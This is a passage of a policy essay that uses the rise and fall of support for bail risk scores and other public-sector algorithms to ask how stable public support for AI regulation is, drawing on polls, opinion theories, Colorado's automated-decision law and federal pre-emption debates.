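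Results for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, came out on 13 August. The model had lowered nearly 40 percent of the teachers' grades. Pupils protested outside the education ministry and parents complained to members of Parliament, including many in the governing party. On 17 August the government gave pupils their teachers' grades, or the model's where those were higher. Scotland had abandoned a similar system six days earlier.

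Statisticians and a parliamentary committee had raised concerns before the results, but the government did not change course until families objected. Those families were unusually well placed to object, because hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning and many could compare them with what their teachers had predicted. A defendant receives a risk score alone, when few people sympathise with him, and never learns what the judge would have done without it. The government could also use the grades teachers had already submitted, while opponents of pretrial tools had to choose between cash bail and a system that legislators had yet to write.

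### What the cases share

| | Pretrial tools | Predictive policing | Police facial recognition | Child welfare screening | England's exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early praise** | Press, foundation, reformers | Press, police, federal government | Mainly police | Press, county, some local advocates | Little |
| **First organised criticism** | 2017–18 | August 2016 | By 2018 | By January 2018 | Expert warnings before results |
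| **Triggering event** | ProPublica's story; California's rewritten bill | Audits; 2020 protests | Fear of surveillance, no single event | Associated Press story, in Oregon perhaps | Results day |
| **Who moved** | Some reform groups | Police departments and cities | Cities and states, in both directions | Some agencies | Pupils and parents, then government |
| **Legal response** | Repeals, validation rules, new mandates | A few city bans; partial EU ban | Bans, some repealed | Mostly agency decisions | Teachers' grades restored |
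| **Position in 2026** | Widely used | Still sold and used | Varies by place | Growing with federal money | Exams decide grades again |

In all four American cases, critics including the ACLU objected to racial bias. Groups that had developed an argument about police data in 2016 could apply it to bail in 2018, so the four cases are weaker evidence of a general public reaction to algorithms than four independent controversies would be.

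The tools also tended to survive. Cities banned some uses and agencies cancelled some contracts, but the same methods came back in response to rising crime or federal funding, sometimes under another name. Only England's grading model disappeared completely, and it had been expected to replace exams only temporarily.

Pretrial tools stand out because reform groups had campaigned for them. The civil rights coalition that attacked predictive policing had never endorsed it, and Santa Cruz's change of course began with a new police chief. The Pretrial Justice Institute's public admission that it had been wrong has no close parallel in the other cases.

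This evidence doesn't show how often opinion reverses. These tools, like the three states that König and Wenzelburger studied, are known for the disputes over them. A fair count would have to include tools that never made the news.

Most American child welfare agencies still use manual risk forms, according to the Administration for Children and Families. A caseworker answers preset questions, and each answer carries a preset weight, which produces a statistical score much like the PSA. The Administration says the forms predict poorly, though it is promoting their replacement. The forms have had critics for years, but opinion does not seem to have swung from public celebration to rejection as it did over bail. When Oregon dropped its algorithm to make screening fairer, it switched to Structured Decision Making, a system of standard forms that many other states and counties already used.

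## What the episode implies for public support for AI regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, according to recent polls, but the polls can't show how long that support will last. The Pretrial Justice Institute promoted risk tools for years before rejecting them all. The California ACLU went from sponsoring a bill to opposing it in three weeks. Voters might change their minds about AI laws even more easily, since most have thought about them far less than those groups' staff had thought about bail.

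The bail dispute supports at least three lessons. Public support for AI regulation may be fragile, because voters know little and follow organisations that can reverse their positions. Or people may consistently want someone to oversee these systems, and change their minds only about particular methods of oversight. Or the dispute may have little bearing on AI in general, because a nine-factor formula for bail hearings is so unlike the AI most people have in mind.

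### Requiring, regulating and banning

A legislature can require courts to use a risk tool, regulate how they use it, or ban it. Oklahoma's new law requires one in at least some districts, California's Senate Bill 36 makes counties test their tools and publish the results, and Iowa's 2019 budget banned the PSA. All three are government rules about algorithms, so a poll on whether the government should regulate algorithms will count their supporters together.

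Many of the people who turned against the tools could have supported regulating them both before and after they changed their minds. The defender organisations attached conditions to the tools from the start, and the 2018 joint statement asked for independent testing wherever courts kept them. The swing against risk scores was also a demand for restriction. It shows that organisations can turn against a technology within a few years, but it doesn't show that they lose interest in regulating it.

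The No vote on Proposition 25 defeated both a requirement to use algorithms and the accompanying rules for their use. The result therefore does not show whether Californians wanted more regulation of the tools that most counties went on using.

### Two theories of public opinion

One theory holds that voters take their views from leaders they trust. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that on issues that divide the parties, people tend to adopt the position of their own party's politicians and pay less attention to the arguments. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people who follow politics closely pick up the most cues from leaders. In his account, these well-informed people are the most likely to agree with the parties' leaders when those leaders agree with each other, and the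 first to divide along party lines when they don't.

The rival theory, which Christopher Wlezien set out in 1995, compares the public to a thermostat. People ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and for less when it has gone too far. In its simplest form:

*R* = *I* − *P*

Here *I* is the amount of regulation a person would ideally have, *P* is the amount that exists, and *R* is how much more the person wants. Suppose a voter's ideal is 6 on a scale of 10 and the current level is 2. She tells a pollster that the government does too little. If Congress then passes a strict law that raises the level to 7, she says the government does too much, even though her ideal is still 6.

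The two theories predict different reactions to a federal government that tries to block state AI laws, as the Trump administration has done since December 2025. If voters follow cues from party leaders, Republicans should want less regulation and Democrats more. If voters behave like a thermostat, people in both parties should want more. The thermostat theory also predicts that demand for further regulation will fall after a strict new law passes, even if no leader attacks the law.

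Alaska's bail reform looks like an example of a thermostatic response, since legislators made release easier and voters soon elected a governor who promised to undo the change. Proposition 25 is a weaker example because no county had ever operated under Senate Bill 10, so voters could react only against what they expected the law to do.

People's views of existing or planned rules and their political alignment may both influence support for AI regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on whether respondents thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate, as the thermostat theory would predict, and also on their political alignment. Because the survey was taken only once, it cannot show that anyone's opinion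 changed.

### Why support might be fragile

Voters know very little about the algorithms their governments use. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) surveyed residents of the Pennsylvania county in April and May 2021. The county had a pretrial risk tool and the child welfare score that the New York Times Magazine had covered three years earlier, but only 8 percent of the 1,566 respondents said they knew of any algorithm that the county or the city of Pittsburgh used to make decisions. The respondents were volunteers from a research registry, so the figure is approximate, though such volunteers probably know more than average about government algorithms.

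Familiarity with AI isn't obviously growing either. In April 2025, 47 percent of adults said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI, and in March 2026, 45 percent did (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). About half of the local elected officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs.

People who know little about a subject have good reason to follow someone else, and there are signs that they follow their party. Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). By 2026 Republicans viewed the companies more favourably, and Democrats had almost no favourable views of them. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI had fallen by nine percentage points since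 2023, to 50 percent. Among Democrats it rose from 46 to 51 percent over the same period, Mahoning Matters reported. The national total changed little.

If voters do follow cues, support for a bill could look solid until a trusted organisation attacks it. Suppose 70 percent of voters favour a bill that makes companies audit AI systems for bias, but 40 of those 70 points come from people who know only that reform groups like it. Legislators weaken the audits, the reform groups withdraw their support, and half of those people do the same. Support falls to 50 percent, although voters have learned nothing new about audits. Something like this may have happened in California, where reformers withdrew their support from the rewritten bill and most undecided voters seem to have voted No.

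The same referendum is also a problem for this argument, because millions of Biden voters rejected Proposition 25 although their party's leaders supported it. A defender of the cue theory can answer that the cues conflicted, since some civil rights groups opposed the measure. That's fair, but with respected groups on both sides, the theory could have explained either result.

Cues from the White House haven't turned Republican voters against regulation so far. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, more than a year into an administration that favoured deregulating AI. It found that 65 percent, including a majority of Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate it. The question measures what the thermostat theory calls *R*, whether people want more or less regulation than they have, so they may have been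 reacting to the deregulation.

### Signs of a steady demand for oversight

The best evidence that the public did not simply follow the reform groups is a survey taken just before many of those groups changed position. *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Smith, 2018) reported a Pew survey of 4,594 American adults from 29 May to 11 June 2018, a year after the defender organisations had endorsed pretrial tools and seven weeks before the joint statement against them. Interviewers asked about parole rather than bail. They described a program that collects data about people up for parole, compares it with data about others convicted of crimes, and produces a score to help decide whether to release them.

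Half of respondents thought this kind of score was fair to the people scored, and 49 percent thought it would work, but 56 percent called it unacceptable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public attitudes toward algorithms shaped by privacy concerns, desire for ‘human element’*. The margin of error was 2.4 points, so a majority probably disapproved of such scores before the joint statement. Sixty-one percent of Black respondents thought the score would be unfair, compared with 49 percent of white and 38 percent of Hispanic respondents.

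The objectors' main reason also differed from the advocates'. About half of the people who found the parole score unacceptable said that individuals differ or that a score leaves no room for people to change. A calibrated tool with equal error rates would not satisfy them. Their complaint is closer to the one Quentin Kopp made in California's voter guide, that a defendant would be at the mercy of a computer.

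The survey is limited evidence that public opinion held steady. ProPublica's story had come out two years earlier, so some respondents may have got their doubts from it. No one had asked the same question in 2014, when press coverage was more favorable. People may also feel differently about someone convicted of a crime than about someone awaiting trial.

Support for regulation is also broad outside the United States. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. They asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was above the midpoint in every country, and Americans were among the three most supportive groups. Neither left–right ideology nor trust in government predicted a person's answer. People who saw AI as a high risk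 were more likely to agree, and so were people who knew more about it. The link with knowledge suggests that support for regulation does not depend on ignorance of AI.

The researchers then showed people pairs of invented proposals that varied in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That was roughly four times the gap for either of the other two features, and it was similar for AI at work, in policing and in war.

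Lundgren and Tallberg counted respondents as elite if they had a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. These respondents preferred safety less strongly than others did, and preferred government to company control more strongly. They are a different elite from the advocacy groups and officeholders who changed their positions over bail, though such organisations recruit many of their staff from the same class. The gap on safety suggests that people who write AI laws may settle for less safety than voters want, but it doesn't show that voters would then follow them.

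On this reading, the California ACLU's withdrawal from Senate Bill 10 is typical of how support changes. The group kept the same aim but stopped supporting the bill after the bill changed. Voters might likewise keep wanting oversight of AI while rejecting one law after another. But "AI requires regulation" is easy to agree with, and if public support lasts only for that general claim, it would be steady but give legislators little help in passing a law.

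### When the question changes instead of the answer

Polls on AI use such different questions that comparing their results can easily suggest a trend that isn't there. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), an advocacy group's digest, reports that 97 percent of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. In the same survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Gallup's own summary adds that Americans favour US advancement in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority still chose the rules, though Republicans were more opposed than others.

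The figures of 97 percent, 80 percent and a majority don't show support declining over time, because each question mentioned a larger drawback than the one before, and two of the questions came from the same survey. The 12-point gap in Lundgren and Tallberg's study isn't comparable with any of these figures, because their respondents were weighing three features of a proposal at once.

Opinion about algorithms in criminal justice varies just as much with the question. In Allegheny County, 37 percent of respondents agreed that governments should use algorithms in criminal justice, compared with 71 percent for transport. Yet 78 percent of Oklahoma voters supported risk assessments in the CPAC survey. Oklahomans may be more supportive of the tools, but the word "algorithm" probably matters too, since a "risk assessment" sounds like something a careful official would do. Awareness also varied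 with the question in the Allegheny survey. Just 8 percent of respondents said they knew of any algorithms, but when the researchers listed particular ones, including smart traffic lights, only 34 percent had heard of none of them.

Measuring a real change in opinion over time requires repeating the same question. Gallup (2026) has repeatedly asked whether AI does more harm than good. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, asking each time whether they agreed that the government should regulate AI. The table shows their results alongside those for the other repeated questions.

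| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, adults) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, Republicans) | 59% in 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, Democrats) | 46% in 2023 | 51% in 2025 |
| Know a great deal or a good amount about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, adults) | 47% in 2025 | 45% in 2026 |
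| The government should regulate AI (Hatz and colleagues, Republican officials) | 43% in 2022 | 68% in 2023 |
| The government should regulate AI (Hatz and colleagues, Democratic officials) | 75% in 2022 | 84% in 2023 |

Gallup's figures for 2023 and 2026 are similar, but attitudes were more favorable in 2025. Semafor described the latest result as a negative turn after two years of improving attitudes, and noted that nearly half of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good. The 2025 poll alone would have suggested that people were getting used to the technology.

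The officials' answers changed most. Their overall support for regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent in a year, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The increase is hard to reconcile with a fixed demand for oversight. Party cues don't explain it neatly either, because support rose among officials in both parties, and more among Republicans. A visible event seems to have raised the amount of regulation officials thought necessary, and another could presumably lower it.

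Democrats can doubt the current government's ability to regulate AI and still want regulation. In 2025, 36 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, while more than half of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, according to Tech Brew (2025). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes the Democrats' greater scepticism as a shift from earlier surveys, and the shift coincides with a Republican presidency.

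Such doubts may matter more for drastic measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 American survey, people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link for agreement with the general statement that AI requires regulation. The surveys differ in year, country and wording, but it would make sense for people to want a trustworthy government before they let it ban something.

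### A court formula and a chatbot

Few people other than judges, lawyers and defendants ever see a pretrial risk score. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day. These users can form opinions about the technology from their own experience, without relying on the ACLU or a newspaper to learn what it does. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people prefer safety more strongly if they think AI is risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. The researchers compare AI with nuclear power, where a prominent event can change what people want from regulators.

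The politics of bail were also unusual. Reformers' opinions of the tools depended partly on their views on bail, preventive detention and judges. A law on safety tests for large AI models affects no group comparable to the bail companies' customers, and it doesn't determine whether anyone is held in jail.

Attitudes toward one algorithm don't reliably transfer to another. In the 2018 Pew survey, 50 percent of respondents thought a parole score would be fair, but only 32 percent thought so of a score companies would use to decide whom to offer loans and discounts. Black respondents were more doubtful than white respondents about the parole score and less doubtful about the financial one. If the same people judge two scores so differently, their views on bail algorithms are a poor guide to their views on AI that writes software or designs drugs.

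The bail dispute is probably a better guide to public support for laws on automated decisions about jobs, homes and loans than to support for laws on the most powerful AI models. Laws on such decisions address the same question about bias that ProPublica raised about COMPAS, and many of the same civil rights groups campaign for them. In Hatz and colleagues' survey, 55 percent of local officials favoured stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions.

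### Colorado's law on automated decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, a law on high-risk AI systems, mainly those that help decide who gets things like jobs, homes and loans. It required companies that use these systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators later postponed the law's effective date from February 2026 to 30 June.

Colorado's original AI law never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, but no court had decided whether the law was valid when legislators replaced it. Senators introduced the new bill, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General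 Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The new law relies mainly on companies telling people about decisions after making them. Suppose a landlord uses a scoring system to screen tenants and rejects an applicant. The landlord must have told her that the system was in use, and must explain its role in plain language within 30 days. She can see the personal data it used, correct mistakes, and ask for a person to review the decision. If the system confused her with someone who had been evicted, these rights could get her the flat.

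If the data are accurate but the system turns away far more Black applicants than white ones, the new rights help her less, because she can't see the pattern in her own file. She could still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new law sets out how courts should divide fault between the landlord and the software's developer. But it creates no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking action.

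Whether this was a retreat depends on what people had valued in the old law. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, James Coleman, a Senate sponsor, said that the bill protects consumers and "is reasonable for businesses to comply with". The Colorado House Democrats noted that it followed many recommendations from a task force the governor had convened. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the bill removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

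Legislators likewise removed the tests for racial bias from Senate Bill 10 when they rewrote it. In both states, lawmakers kept the general aim and bargained away the checks that were hardest to comply with. However, nobody in Colorado has forced a referendum, so voters there have not had to accept or reject the result as a whole.

Both sides are still trying to influence the rules. The state's Department of Law published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. At the same hearing, EPIC argued for stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explained in *A view from DC* that the duties begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's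 regulations on automated decisions.

Colorado legislators repealed and replaced the state's main AI law under pressure from companies and a federal lawsuit, so their choices are not evidence that Coloradans changed their minds. People who think support is fragile can cite the almost unanimous repeal, which came before the law had protected anyone, while people who think the demand for oversight is steady can cite the legislature's decision to replace the law within two weeks. The law also has limited relevance to bail, since its list of important decisions covers jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and public benefits, but not release from jail.

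### Whether Washington can override the states

The federal government can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

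In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Neither of these federal actions is a statute, and no court had ruled on the administration's theory by the end of November.

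Proposals in Congress have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft from early June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 23 July they introduced a smaller bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill would make the largest developers of advanced models assess catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate the companies and people who use AI.

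In November Trahan proposed a further change, which Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption". If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, the July bill would bar a state from requiring a report within three days. Under Trahan's version, the state's stricter deadline would stand, and the federal deadline would apply wherever a state had a weaker rule or none.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not pre-empted state AI laws, so states can still enforce them. Any bill this Congress leaves unfinished will have to start again in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign. The change of majority will therefore alter the prospects for AI law, but it doesn't show how much regulation voters wanted.

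Polls don't settle the matter either, because a person who thinks the government does too little could favour pre-emption, expecting a strong national standard, or oppose it, expecting a weak one. Opponents of risk tools faced a similar choice over Proposition 25. The 99–1 vote and the bipartisan bill are evidence against the idea that opinion on AI has hardened along party lines. They also make the cue theory hard to test for now, because Republican voters have heard different things from the president and from Republicans in Congress.

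Voters split more clearly along party lines on some details of regulation. In a Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered voters in May, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. If voters support regulation in general but split by party over its design, a bill could lose much of its support between the first announcement and the final text.

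### Evidence that would decide between the readings

Pollsters could test these readings by describing an AI law to everyone in a survey and telling a randomly chosen half that a group they trust opposes it. They would then ask everyone about that law and about oversight in general. The table shows the results expected under each reading for this test and three others.

| Test | If support is fragile | If the demand for oversight is steady | If court tools are a separate case |
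|---|---|---|---|
| Tell half the respondents that a trusted group opposes a law | Support falls for the law and for oversight in general | Support falls for the law only | The effect differs between bail scores and other AI |
| Ask the same people the same questions for several years | They follow their party's leaders when those leaders switch | Their ideal level of oversight hardly changes | Their views on the two subjects move independently |
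| Ask separately about requiring, regulating and banning a tool | Many people give a different answer a month later | People consistently want rules but disagree about which | Answers about bail scores don't predict answers about chatbots |
| Compare opinion before and after a strict law takes effect | Demand for more regulation falls only if leaders attack the law | Demand for more regulation falls because people have what they wanted | A law on court tools has no effect on demand for other AI rules |

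The wording of the questions would matter in the last test. If pollsters asked only whether the government does too little, they could not tell a satisfied voter from one who had lost interest in regulation, because both would stop answering yes. They would also need to ask what rules people want a company or court to follow, regardless of what the law already requires.

The survey experiment would be the easiest test to run, but it could exaggerate the effect of cues because people hear from one group seconds before they answer. In a campaign like California's, they hear from dozens of groups over several months, and many of the cues cancel out. Following the same people for years would avoid that problem, but it would cost more and produce no answer until a party or organisation reversed its position.

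From 1 January 2027, companies in Colorado must tell people about automated decisions. Researchers could compare opinion there with opinion in a neighbouring state without such a law by surveying residents of both in December 2026 and again a year later. If few people notice the disclosures, the difference may be too small to detect. Without the first survey, researchers won't know what Coloradans thought before the law took effect. The same lack of earlier survey data is the main gap in the evidence about bail.
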